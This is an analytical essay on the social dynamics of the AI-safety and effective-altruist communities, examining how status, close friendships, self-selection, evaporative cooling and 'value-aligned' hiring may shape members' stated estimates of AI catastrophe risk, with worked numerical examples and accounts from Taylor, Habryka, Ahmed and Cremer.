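Members of a community could have similar p(doom)s because they have seen the same evidence. If so, each person should give about the same number to any audience and change it when new experiments come out. If status influences the numbers, they should change with the audience even when the evidence stays the same. Shared evidence is a poor explanation for the rapid change of tone that Yudkowsky noticed in 2022, since he attributed it to his own announcement. One commenter did treat Yudkowsky's list of reasons for disaster as evidence, but became more optimistic after reading it because he had expected new obstacles and found none.

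Self-sorting could produce the same pattern even if everyone states their views honestly. If 70 people in a group think the risk is 40 per cent and 30 think it is 5 per cent, the average is 29.5 per cent. If 20 of the optimists leave, the average rises to about 36 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. One forum member reported that some AI researchers had started working on AGI because the safety arguments persuaded them that it was possible and important, but not that alignment was extremely hard. He thought the community's echo-chamber qualities filtered such people out. This also weakens a favourite argument of pessimists, that people grow more pessimistic the more seriously they think about AI, because those who think about it seriously and conclude that it will be fine often move on to other things and are not counted.

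Separating sorting from status would require following the same people for several years. Under pure sorting, a researcher's p(doom) stays about where it was when she joined. Status can also cause sorting, if optimists leave because people treat them as naive.

People may also defer to someone they think knows more. A researcher who takes her estimate from Christiano should give the same one in an anonymous survey as in public, and should change it if he changes his. If she only wants his approval, her anonymous answer should differ from her public one. Asking how she arrived at the estimate also helps, because a person who defers has no reason to hide it, whereas someone who wants to look well read will prefer to present her own argument.

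The estimates people see are also an unrepresentative sample of the estimates people hold. In the debate over *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one participant argued that forecasts of imminent AI spread more easily than forecasts of distant AI, for reasons that had little to do with which ones deserved attention. He advised readers to correct for this before deciding how much weight to give forecasts of imminent AI. A forum could therefore seem much gloomier than its members are, even if none of them cared about status. Comparing the estimates in widely shared posts with those from a random sample of members would test this.

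### Votes and surveys

Nobody seems to have used forum votes to properly test what a community rewards, although the votes are readily available. Comparing the scores of a few famous posts would not be enough, because well-known authors get more readers whatever they argue, well-written posts get more votes, and on LessWrong the votes of highly rated users count for more than those of newcomers. People who disliked the forum's opinions may also have left before they could vote.

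LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. A researcher could collect several thousand comments on AI risk, have people who don't know the authors rate how well each one argues, and then compare equally well-argued optimistic and pessimistic comments by authors of similar reputation. If the optimistic comments got lower quality votes, by more than the agreement votes would predict, that would be evidence for the hypothesis.

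An experiment would be better still. Two hundred forum members could read a short essay about alignment and rate its author's competence from 1 to 7. The copies would be identical except that the author gives a p(doom) of 5 per cent in half of them and 50 per cent in the rest. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. If the status hypothesis is right, forum members will rate the pessimistic author higher, and machine-learning academics will rate the optimistic author higher. This would test only how listeners judge speakers. Testing whether speakers change what they say in response would require comparing public and anonymous answers.

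Differences in p(doom) between groups can't show whether status affects the views people express. Field found a link between concern and familiarity with AI safety, which could mean that reading the arguments makes people worried, or that worried people read more. Field's survey also included too few safety researchers for a useful comparison with everyone else.

Surveys also miss people who don't answer, which can bias the results. When someone raised this objection to a survey in which 40 per cent of researchers put at least a 10 per cent chance on extinction or something similarly bad, Christiano asked how large the bias could be. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 25 per cent, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 18 per cent. In either case, many machine-learning researchers have a p(doom) of at least 10 per cent,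 so one who thinks that admitting to such an estimate would mark her as incompetent may be misjudging her colleagues.

### After the lab leaders raised the alarm

The pessimists' complaint that labs reward cheerfulness is hard to apply to every lab, because some chief executives have voiced pessimism themselves. Three signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down. An Anthropic employee who talks about catastrophe is now expressing a concern her chief executive shares. This doesn't refute the complaint about earlier years, and an executive who warns that his product may be dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. Mark Zuckerberg's irritation at his rivals' "doom" suggests that talk of catastrophe might still be unwelcome at Meta.

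This change helps test the status hypothesis. If lab employees had been lowering their public estimates to please their superiors, those at Anthropic should have raised theirs after September by more than those at Meta, while anonymous estimates at the two companies should have moved by similar amounts. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade is a single data point, came before Amodei's essay, and isn't especially high by the standards of LessWrong.

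Alarm from executives also makes a high p(doom) less useful as a sign of status on the forums. Someone who wants to show that she takes the problem more seriously than others may need to give a larger number or demand that the labs stop altogether. She would then seem to be growing more pessimistic even if her private estimate hadn't changed. Her behavior would look the same as an honest reaction to the events of 2026, which gave people plenty of reasons to worry.

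Some people are still openly optimistic. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text for its critics to answer. They wrote for Mechanize, an AI company, and had a commercial reason to be unconvinced by the critics who had told them its work would destroy the world. An effective altruist who liked the essay reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter there objected to its demand for empirical evidence by pointing out that Yudkowsky had anticipated it years earlier, and linked to the relevant entry on LessWrong. His reply may be a good answer, but it also shows other forum members that he has read Yudkowsky.

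## Close social circles and the cost of dissent

Someone who falls out with a colleague can usually go home to friends who have never heard of the dispute. In alignment research, though, the colleague may also be a researcher's housemate or her partner's best friend, and may later referee her grant application. If he takes the disagreement badly, she could lose several relationships.

Nobody seems to have measured how common such overlaps are, but people in the field often describe them. One effective altruist estimated that more than 80 per cent of their friends were in the movement or close to it, and said many people they knew worked 50 to 60 hours a week, which leaves little time for anyone else. A close circle also limits what a researcher hears. Friends who are nurses or teachers will sometimes need her to explain why she expects a catastrophe, and will ask questions her colleagues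 wouldn't think of. She may go months without hearing such a question if all her friends read the same forums.

The fear of losing friends is different from the desire for status. A researcher may not care whether anyone cites her or invites her to speak, and still keep quiet about a disagreement because it would hurt her housemate. High status can make dissent safer, as it did when Paul Christiano criticised Yudkowsky, but it doesn't protect friendships. A researcher with fifteen years in the field may have more friends to lose than a newcomer.

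### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and went to events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that she and many others had spent most of their social lives "in the community". They spent much of that time "debugging", which meant trying to fix one another's psychological problems. Some of her most important friendships, including one with a housemate, grew out of a shared interest in debugging. She had heard that at CFAR, it sometimes got mixed up with disputes that could end in someone leaving the organisation.

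Taylor thought human-level AI was further off than the leadership did, and people put a lot of effort into changing her mind. One person told her that to think so, she must believe she was better at "meta-rationality" than Eliezer Yudkowsky. She added that Yudkowsky would have strongly rejected this way of arguing. People also discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive, saying that an open discussion among rationalists could make it come sooner. That reason is hard to argue against, because the argument would be part of the discussion they wanted to avoid.

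Taylor was afraid that people would call her crazy and marginalise her. She also cared about her former colleagues and didn't want to hurt them by writing about her experience. Her fear could be about status, but someone with no interest in her own standing could be just as concerned about hurting colleagues. Taylor published her account about four years after leaving MIRI, and only after LessWrong readers had responded well to Zoe Curzi's criticism of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation. She did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google, and she had met many of her current friends through MIRI and the community around it.

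Taylor's post started a long dispute. She had had a psychotic episode in October 2017, which she linked partly to the pressures around MIRI and CFAR. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, commented on the post that she had left out a more likely cause, a group of dissidents she had belonged to. He said the group taught people to distrust both organisations and encouraged them to take psychedelic drugs, though he admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of his points. If he was right, the harm came less from MIRI than from a close circle of its critics.

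According to Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), her post had a score above 200 before Alexander commented. When she wrote the follow-up that December, the post's score had dropped to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Readers may have reasonably concluded that she had left out something important, as Yudkowsky and others said. But another researcher could have seen the score fall and decided against publishing her own complaint.

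Others disputed how insular the organisations were. When a pseudonymous commenter claimed that CFAR staff spent most of their time together and looked down on outsiders, a former employee replied that "zero percent" of this matched their experience, and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there. Someone writing as Taylor's former employer thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. This person had hesitated to criticise her post because others might conclude that they couldn't complain about an employer without the employer joining the discussion.

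These accounts are compatible if people at the same small organisations had very different lives outside work. Taylor's account can't show how common her experience was, but it describes one researcher who disagreed with her colleagues about timelines and, at least for a while, did not publish her view.

### Habryka on the wish to fit in

In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a more general explanation of how such groups go wrong. He had been thinking about the question since the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective-altruist causes. He argued that the wish to fit in explains both why most people are conventional and why some groups become extreme. He thought around 90 per cent of people could be pressured into extreme beliefs if they ended up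 in the wrong group. He observed that people rarely leave such a group, even when they could find a better one with a few weeks' effort.

In his account, the trouble starts when a group forms around a demanding standard, such as doing as much good as possible. Members earn respect by showing they meet it. If they are insecure or competing for something scarce, each tries to look more devoted than the others. People who find this too much leave, and the standard rises for everyone who stays. A member can privately think the standard is silly and still follow it because she thinks everyone else expects it.

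Habryka gave this explanation at most a 50 per cent chance of accounting for the cases he had in mind, which involved fraud and other reckless behaviour. Applying it to estimates of AI risk goes beyond those cases, but it is plausible because stating a more alarming view is a much easier way to show devotion than giving away one's savings.

One commenter thought Habryka was worried about the wrong people. Plenty of churchgoers come for the company and don't believe very much, and in the commenter's view they stay sane while the sincere believers go to extremes. If that is right, a researcher who mainly wants to keep her friends may repeat their opinions but is unlikely to do anything drastic because of them. Another commenter pointed out that people in all three groups Habryka had named lived and worked together. Someone replied that people at universities and in religious communities do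 that too.

Habryka advised people to belong to at least two social groups, even if both are intense. This should make dissent easier, because a researcher with friends elsewhere has less to lose. Being able to afford to leave also matters. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that most members of dysfunctional rationalist groups were in precarious positions, such as being unemployed, mentally ill or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. A well-paid researcher at a frontier lab can move out of a shared house much more easily.

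### Evaporative cooling

Rationalists use the term "evaporative cooling" for what happens when a group's average opinion becomes more extreme because moderates leave. The name comes from physics, where a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

Suppose nine researchers have p(doom)s of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 per cent, and each will leave if the group's average is at least 25 points above her own estimate. The average starts at 50, so the researchers at 10 and 20 leave. That raises the average to 60, and the one at 30 leaves. The average is now 65, so the one at 40 leaves too, though she was only 10 points below the average at the start. The average of the remaining five is 70, so the group's average has risen by 20 points without anyone changing her estimate.

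If the nine liked one another enough to put up with a gap of 45 points, nobody would leave. But the four who were least worried might say nothing to keep the peace, and the estimates anyone heard would still average 70. A visitor who only listened to the conversation couldn't tell whether the four had left or gone quiet, but an anonymous survey of the members would average 70 if they had left and 50 if they had stayed.

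The process can also make a group less worried, for instance at a company whose most alarmed employees resign.

### The Ahmed study

Unlike Taylor and Habryka, who wrote as insiders, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies AI and society, first noticed the AI safety community from outside, as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that its members had struck her as tightly clustered but not mainstream. She decided to study them in 2022, when FTX money was about to give them much more influence.

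In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions in the AI safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography, a study based on closely observing what a group does. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its community-building and research reinforced each other.

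Ahmed and colleagues imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group and reads books like *Superintelligence*. Discussions in the group and on the forums persuade her to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers posted on the same forums. No one has pressed her to agree with anything, but the people who could tell her she is mistaken about AI are largely the people who helped her choose her career, and she may have few other friends who know the subject.

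Ahmed also told Hendrix that she used to meet people in effective-altruist merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." They stayed for the company and were willing to admit their doubts to an outsider, though that is less risky than admitting them to a housemate.

Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community's practices sustain it. Their description of those practices is weaker evidence of how much the community changes anyone's mind, because it can't show what a member would have believed without her friends. They also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. Their paper appeared in a special issue whose editors wanted to publish criticism of powerful people in AI that other venues had resisted. Contributors to the issue were also refereed by colleagues,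 since they reviewed one another's papers.

### Engagement and concern about AI

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys effective altruists and has found that more engaged members tend to give AI risk a higher priority. Conformity would produce this pattern, since engaged members are likely to have more friends in the movement. But they have probably also read more about AI, and some may have found the arguments convincing.

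The pattern could also arise if members who don't put AI first are more likely to drift away, perhaps because they get tired of hearing about it. If a survey counts working for an effective-altruist organisation as engagement, part of the link also comes from how the survey measures engagement, because many of those jobs are in AI safety.

These causes can reinforce one another. One effective altruist thought that the movement's AI safety circles had a narrow view of the world, and that this began mostly with self-selection, because people who feel the danger strongly are the most likely to join. In this account, some of them become senior and decide which research gets funded, and newcomers then adopt their views. The author admitted that it was based on "vibes" from several years of meeting people in the field.

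Friends don't normally see each other's survey answers, so if conformity explains part of the difference, it has probably changed what engaged members believe and not just what they say.

A training programme that houses its participants could test the influence of friends more directly. It could assign housemates at random and privately ask everyone for their p(doom) at the beginning and the end. If participants' estimates moved towards those of their housemates, self-sorting couldn't be the reason. The result still wouldn't show whether they had been persuaded or had wanted to fit in, because housemates also hear each other's arguments.

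### Trust between friends

Close friends can often disagree more bluntly than strangers can, and Loury's theory of self-censorship suggests why. On his account, people hold an awkward opinion against a speaker because of what it might reveal about her values, but her friends already know them. If a researcher tells her housemate of five years that his project is useless, they may have an unpleasant evening, but he won't suspect her of not caring about AI risk, as someone she has just met at a conference might. Friendship may therefore make dissent harder in some ways and easier in others. This could be why Asch's subjects conformed about as much at the college where they often knew members of the majority as at the other two.

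The reaction to Taylor's post is modest evidence that people in a close circle can argue openly. The post was highly critical of MIRI and CFAR, and staff from both organisations debated her claims under it at length and in public. One former employee, who hadn't much enjoyed working there, thought the staff were honestly trying to find out what had happened. In this person's view, Leverage employees had only tried to protect their reputations in similar discussions. Still, the debate began only after Taylor took the risk of speaking first.

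Friends who are frank with each other in private may hold back in public. Two housemates could argue about AI timelines every night but, out of loyalty, not mention each other's mistakes in their published work. Their readers would then see more agreement than there is.

### A larger and more scattered field

Alignment research has grown a great deal since Taylor left MIRI, and a researcher who falls out with one group now has more places to go. Ahmed and colleagues described the community's members as spread across the tech industry, universities and policy organisations. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology paper that mapped collaborations on AI safety publications, found that individual researchers with mixed credentials connected universities with companies.

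Some of the newer researchers have little to do with the older communities. The effective altruist who relied on "vibes" described people in AI safety as focused on AI and sure of disaster. A safety researcher replied that this was wrong about the wider field, and that people at a recent conference on safe and ethical AI, for example, expressed a lot of uncertainty and also worried about inequality, war, pandemics and the climate. The effective altruist agreed and said the criticism was meant only for effective altruists.

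But growth has not brought much contact with some of the field's critics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from some of academia's problems but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own group, and that the connections between the two groups are fragile. A safety researcher now has many more potential colleagues than Taylor had, but may still rarely work with anyone who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to worry about.

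## Hiring for mission fit and "value alignment"

Colleagues in AI safety may agree with one another partly because their employers chose people who already agreed. Mission fit is a hiring criterion that asks whether a candidate shares an organisation's purpose. Effective altruists more often talk about "value alignment", which means how far a person shares the community's goals, and often its methods and conclusions as well. (The phrase has nothing to do with aligning AI systems.)

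When a recruiter at an organisation that works on AI risk asks a candidate why she wants the job, he is mostly testing whether she shares its purpose, such as preventing a catastrophe. Asking how she would choose between two research projects tests her methods, and asking for her p(doom), or whether the labs should slow down, tests her conclusions.

In this field, a candidate's commitment to the mission is unusually hard to separate from her beliefs about the risk. A hospital can hire a nurse who wants patients to recover, whatever she thinks causes disease. But someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million has little reason to spend her career preventing it. So a recruiter who asks only about commitment to the mission will still hire mostly people who think the risk is substantial.

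Effective altruism's official descriptions mostly concern purpose and methods. The movement's main website lists its values as prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truth-seeking and a collaborative spirit, none of which commits anyone to a view about AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, has written that it wants "value-aligned people, who are willing to flexibly shift priorities" to whatever matters most, which seems to require holding conclusions loosely. But CEA also warned that a "less aligned group of individuals" could come to dominate the community, without saying what they would be less aligned with. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, used the term for donors who share "your values and general worldview", which could cover nearly anything.

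### Why an employer might want it

People who care about the purpose of their work need less supervision. Suppose a team runs 200 safety tests a year, and its manager can tolerate skipped steps in four of them. Staff who only want the salary skip steps in 10 per cent of the tests, or 20, so the manager has to recheck about 160 tests to catch 16 of those. Staff who badly want the tests to work skip steps in 2 per cent, or four, so the manager needn't recheck any. The numbers are invented, but much of alignment research is hard to check from outside. When a search for dangerous behaviour finds nothing, a manager often can't tell whether it was thorough or lazy.

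Shared purpose may also stop an organisation from drifting away from its mission. A safety team at a commercial company will often face pressure to do more profitable work, and people who joined to prevent a catastrophe are more likely to object. Some of the work is also sensitive. An employee who can copy a model's weights, or who knows how to get round its safeguards, could do a lot of harm if she didn't care about the consequences.

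Agreement also saves time. A team that had to debate every week whether AI could be dangerous would get little done. One effective altruist compared the movement to a start-up, where the main danger is being too slow. By that reasoning, people worried about extinction might reasonably accept being wrong about many other things if they can act in time.

These arguments support testing candidates' purpose much better than they support testing their conclusions. A researcher with a p(doom) of 3 per cent may run safety tests just as carefully as one with a p(doom) of 50 per cent, because 3 per cent is still a terrible risk. She might be more useful, since she will ask for better evidence before reporting that a model is scheming.

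Professed values are also weak evidence of trustworthiness. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, enthusiastically supported the movement's ideas about the long-term future. In the discussion below Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that large investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank had also missed the problems at FTX, although they had billions at stake and far more financial expertise. Griffes replied that prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and had known FTX's staff for years, which no investor could match in a few months of checks. Both points seem fair. The case shows that a dishonest person can go undetected through years of apparent agreement, though one fraud can't show that people who share a movement's values are less honest than average.

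Another effective altruist, writing about the danger of giving power to the wrong people, thought that character might matter more than philosophy. For example, someone strongly attracted to money is more likely to defect, and someone with little self-awareness is more likely to rationalize what she already wants to do. An interviewer who checks whether a candidate has read the right books will learn little about either trait.

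### Cremer's objections

In a July 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the preference for value alignment. She had been involved in the movement since about 2015. She accepted that people who agree work together more smoothly, but argued that this efficiency would make the movement worse at achieving its goal.

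Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible, but Cremer argued that nobody knows what that requires, so they will make mistakes and need other people to point them out. She thought value alignment makes people less likely to catch each other's mistakes, because those who share values tend to share assumptions, including some that nobody in the group has noticed and so nobody can question.

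Cremer supported the claim that effective altruists think alike with surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81 per cent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right, and 3 per cent favoured deontology, which emphasises duties and rules. Among professional philosophers, the figures were 23 and 25 per cent. Cremer allowed that the effective altruists might simply be right, but thought selection, shared reading or groupthink could also explain the difference. She admitted that there was little data on how similarly members think, and that much of her case rested on her own impressions.

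A few central organisations gave out grants, set research priorities and advised people on careers, and staff moved between them. Each organisation selected people for their values, so the same kind of person kept reaching senior positions and choosing the next recruits.

Cremer then argued that members deferred to these leaders because they thought the leaders were exceptionally intelligent. This makes criticism risky, because if a junior member questions a leader's decision, others may assume that she misunderstood it, even if she actually disagrees with it. Small disagreements are safe, and even welcome, because they show that she can think critically, but objecting to something fundamental could mark her as someone who "doesn't get it".

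Finally, she thought members trusted one another more than they trusted outside experts, so outside criticism didn't make up for the lack of it inside. Together, these premises describe a loop in which leaders hear little dissent, fund and hire people who think as they do, and then hear even less.

Several people told Cremer privately that they shared her worries but were afraid of losing respect or funding if they said so. *The good delusion* (Kinstler, 2022), an article in The Economist's *1843* magazine, likewise reports that many of Cremer's friends in the movement agreed with her but that most of them wouldn't say so publicly. This is evidence of self-censorship, though it comes from people who chose to confide in a known critic.

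### Replies to Cremer

Readers of her post disputed nearly every premise, though they usually agreed with part of it. On homogeneity, one reader found it unsurprising and harmless that people who want to improve the world as much as possible lean towards consequentialism. If so, the survey shows that the movement attracts people who share its purpose, which is little cause for concern. But the same reader thought it was bad that certain political and intellectual traditions were so fashionable among members.

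A reader who had worked in machine learning and philosophy said that pioneers inspired awe in those fields too. Cremer answered that she had never called such deference abnormal, only harmful in a movement with such large ambitions. Another reader thought people became more sceptical as they got closer to doing the work, and that most of the deference came from newcomers and people on the edge of the movement. That would be a serious problem for Cremer's loop, which depends on the people hired being those who don't argue. Asking staff and newcomers the same questions about the leaders' views could test this, but the reader offered only an impression.

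A third reader thought Cremer had overstated the movement's ambitions, and therefore how much diversity it needed. In this reader's view, people concerned with the long term mainly wanted to prevent human extinction, which almost every ethical theory counts as good. They were more like an interest group lobbying for future people than a government deciding everyone's future, and an interest group doesn't need to be diverse. But the reader agreed that members trusted amateur research by their peers too readily and deferred to leaders without checking whether the leaders deserved it. In a later comment, the reader gave MIRI as an example from alignment research, saying people trusted its conclusions because they assumed it had good unpublished reasons for them.

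The response to Cremer's post is some evidence against her argument. According to Kinstler, it became one of the most-read pieces on the forum that year, and the movement later set up a contest for criticism of itself. Cremer went on to do a doctorate with funding from the Future of Humanity Institute, so a prominent critic could still get money from an institution close to the movement. But she thought her post had changed nothing, and she had stopped calling herself an effective altruist by the time it appeared. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, published a paper criticising how the movement studied existential risk. People warned them that they and their institutions might lose funding over it, and some advised them not to publish.

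Cremer was writing about effective altruism in general, and her premises apply unevenly to alignment research. Weak feedback is a bigger problem in alignment research than in distributing mosquito nets, because nobody can count how many catastrophes a theory has prevented. But researchers can try a technique for detecting deceptive models on a test model, and they can learn from a failed experiment that they are wrong even if all their colleagues agree with them. Cremer's argument is strongest for the parts of the field that have no such experiments, such as estimating p(doom) or deciding what labs and governments should do.

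### What "value-aligned" means in practice

ConcernedEAs (2023), an anonymous group of effective altruists, argued in *What actually is "value-alignment"?* that people in the movement who call someone "value-aligned" usually mean that she accepts an orthodoxy which the central organisations share and promote. They rarely mean that she wants to do the most good. The group says this orthodoxy includes utilitarianism, the priority of the long-term future, Bayesian reasoning borrowed from the rationalists, a belief in historical progress, and an approach to existential risk based on estimating the probability of each danger separately and looking for technical fixes.

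Few, if any, of these beliefs follow from wanting to do good. A person could want to help others as much as possible and still think that estimating probabilities of extinction is a waste of time. If recruiters use "value-aligned" in the sense ConcernedEAs described, they are testing whether candidates share certain methods and conclusions while believing they are testing whether candidates want to do good.

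ConcernedEAs proposed that employers say which values they mean by "value alignment", and that they judge a candidate's expertise separately from her perceived intelligence, seniority and orthodoxy. They wanted research organisations to prefer subject experts to prominent insiders. They also wanted employers to seek out people with heretical views, so that teams would have sincere dissenters and wouldn't need to ask orthodox members to play devil's advocate. Asch's finding that a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence gives some support to this last proposal.

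The first person to reply offered a much less demanding definition. Someone is value-aligned if she places some value on benefiting others, even when it leaves her worse off, and thinks that helping more is better than helping less. On this definition, a socialist who sabotages foreign aid shipments is value-aligned, as long as he thinks sabotage is the best way to help and would switch to donating or working on AI alignment if he changed his mind about the facts.

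This definition is tolerant, but it is a weak rebuttal. The commenter did not dispute that people often use "value-aligned" to mean "orthodox" and said only that they were misusing the word. A recruiter who misuses it this way can still reject an applicant for her opinions.

Even the thin definition soon came to include other ideas. The commenter had said that the socialist should respond to new facts about the scale and "tractability" of different problems (effective altruists' word for how much progress extra effort would bring). Another reader objected that this was only a rough proxy for doing good. A communist's efforts might achieve nothing for decades and then a great deal on the day of the revolution, and a recruiter who assessed him by tractability would miss this. The reader thought this was a perfect example of how people bring in unconnected ideas even when they think they are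 talking only about basic values.

Neither ConcernedEAs nor the person who replied counted how people used the word. Someone could fairly easily collect a few hundred uses from the forum and have people who don't know the authors sort them by whether the word refers to purpose, methods or conclusions. Recruiters' private notes would be better evidence, because that is where the word affects who gets a job.

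An organization could also select for methods and be relaxed about everything else. Worley, in *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice*, wrote that his "real allies" were people willing to apply the same sort of methods, whatever their goals. He thought existential risk mattered most and would have given it all of a billion dollars, yet he preferred working with people who disagreed with him but reasoned as he did. If an ally who shared only his conclusions turned against him, they would have no common way to settle the disagreement.

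Commenters asked whether he would ally himself with efficient Nazis, and he said he would, for the sake of consistency. One commenter proposed a more sensible limit, that you can work alongside a cause's supporters only if you would rather give the cause a million dollars than burn the money. An alignment organisation could use a similar test when hiring. It might employ a sceptic who thinks AI risk is exaggerated but wants to find out, and turn down a brilliant reasoner who hopes that machines will replace humanity.

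### The PELTIV scores

In an article for Vox in early 2023, Cremer described an attempt to measure people's value to the movement. She wrote that someone leaked a document to her in 2019 that was circulating at CEA, where some people in leadership positions were testing a metric called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to Cremer, staff would use it to score conference attendees and identify those likely to become highly dedicated, and CEA would share the list with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation. A commenter quoted the passage below Griffes's link to the article.

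The draft had one table for possible donors and another for people who might work for the movement. The criteria included integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness, IQ and "being value-aligned". The test cases were real people, some of whom Cremer knew. The draft also gave an exchange rate of 13 PELTIV points to 3 million "aligned dollars", or about 230,000 dollars a point. People with an IQ of 100 lost points, because only an IQ above 120 earned them.

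The draft also gave low scores to applicants who worked on global poverty or climate change, and the highest to those who worked on AI or directly for effective-altruist organisations. This detail matters most here because it shows applicants being scored on their conclusions. An applicant could share the movement's purpose and methods completely and still lose points for deciding, after weighing the evidence, that malaria is the most urgent problem. The scores may have been meant only as estimates of how much good each career would do, but any such estimate has to assume which problems matter most.

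Cremer acknowledged that the document was clearly a draft. One of its tables was titled "crappy uncalibrated talent table". When she confronted the person behind it, he told her that CEA had discarded the measure, and he agreed that the community should hear about the experiment. Cremer wrote that the community never did. She thought that other metrics, such as "highly engaged EA", had replaced it.

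The commenter who quoted the passage asked CEA what information it was now collecting about members, how it used that information and who else received it. Nobody speaking for CEA answered in that discussion. Others partly defended the idea. One said every charity keeps a database of useful contacts, and that Greenpeace had probably recorded him as a student with little money who might give later. The first commenter doubted that such databases usually include guesses about IQ. Peter Wildeford, another participant, called measuring IQ a stupid idea and added that anyone determined to do it should at least use a proper test.

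CEA did respond to a related complaint. Many of the people Kinstler interviewed wanted to remain anonymous because they feared the community would retaliate by reducing their funding or job opportunities. A CEA spokesman denied that this happened and said constructive dialogue was essential to free thinking, "a core value of effective altruism". He said this months before Cremer's account of PELTIV appeared, so he was not responding to it.

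PELTIV is limited evidence about hiring, because the account is Cremer's, the measure applied to people at conferences more than to job candidates, and CEA apparently never adopted it. But it does show that some people in leadership positions in 2019 thought it was reasonable to score people on their choice of cause, alongside integrity.

### How screening makes a staff uniform

Hiring can quickly produce near-unanimity without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an organisation, half with high estimates of AI risk and half with low ones. A screen that passes 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second leaves 400 and 100, so 80 per cent of the remaining candidates have high estimates. A second, independent screen of the same strength leaves 320 and 20, which raises the share to 94 per cent.

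Each screen multiplies the odds by four (80 divided by 20), so they rise from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 16:1. This holds only if the screens are independent. If a second interviewer asks the same question, and candidates answer and are judged as before, the same people pass and the share stays at 80 per cent.

Weak preferences can add up too. Someone entering the field might typically go through a reading group, a summer programme, a grant, a work trial and an interview. Suppose equal numbers of people with high and low estimates start out, and each stage passes 55 per cent of those with high estimates and 45 per cent of those with low ones. Hardly anyone would notice a bias at any single stage, but after all five, 73 per cent of those left would have high estimates.

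Hiring for mission fit can favour people with high estimates of AI risk even if the employer never asks about risk. If 60 per cent of people with high estimates want to spend their careers on AI safety, and only 15 per cent of people with low estimates do, an employer who asks only about purpose gets the same 4 to 1 ratio. Candidates also screen themselves by deciding whether to apply.

The same calculation shows how much selection it would take to explain the survey that worried Cremer. Philosophers split 23 to 25 between consequentialism and deontology, while effective altruists split 81 to 3. Selection alone could produce that difference if consequentialists were about 29 times as likely as deontologists to join and stay. Two or three screens of the 80 and 20 kind would make a filter that strong. The comparison is rough because most effective altruists weren't philosophers beforehand,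 but it shows that the movement could have reached its present mix of views without anyone being converted or pressured.

An outsider who hears that 94 per cent of an organisation's staff think the risk is high should therefore ask how it hires. The screens described above produce that figure from an evenly split applicant pool. An organisation with the opposite preference could hire from the same pool and end up with 94 per cent who think the risk is low. Each would seem to have a striking consensus among well-informed people before anyone's views had changed on the job.

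Screening also makes the dissenters who get through more likely to be alone in their teams. In a team of four drawn from the original pool, a researcher with a low estimate has a 12.5 per cent chance of having three colleagues with high ones. The chance rises to 51 per cent after one screen and 83 per cent after two. A researcher whose colleagues all disagree with her is in much the same position as Asch's subjects.

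### What applicants learn to say

The arithmetic so far holds only if candidates say what they think. But applicants for good jobs try to find out what the employer wants, which isn't difficult in a small field with public forums. One person told Kinstler that funding was easy to get "if you just talk about what can go wrong, and reference the right people". If that is common advice, some applicants write applications that reflect the funder's beliefs more than their own.

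Suppose half of the 500 applicants with low estimates learn that the organisation prefers high ones and claim to have them. The recruiter still passes 80 per cent of people who say "high" and 20 per cent of people who say "low", so he passes 600 of the 750 who now say "high" and 50 of the 250 who say "low". Of these 650, 92 per cent said the risk is high, but only 400, or 62 per cent, believe it.

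If applicants had answered honestly, 80 per cent of the staff would have been "high" both in private and in public. This group disagrees more in private and less in public. If the new staff keep up their interview answers at work, each will think nearly everyone else is worried about AI, while more than a third privately disagree, so hiring will have created pluralistic ignorance from the start.

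The screen would also have selected mostly sceptics who were willing to hide their scepticism. Of the 250 people with low estimates who passed, 200 had misstated their views. That is a problem for an organisation that hopes its sceptical staff will speak up and correct its mistakes. An honest applicant with a low estimate had a 20 per cent chance of passing and could have raised it to 80 per cent with one insincere answer.

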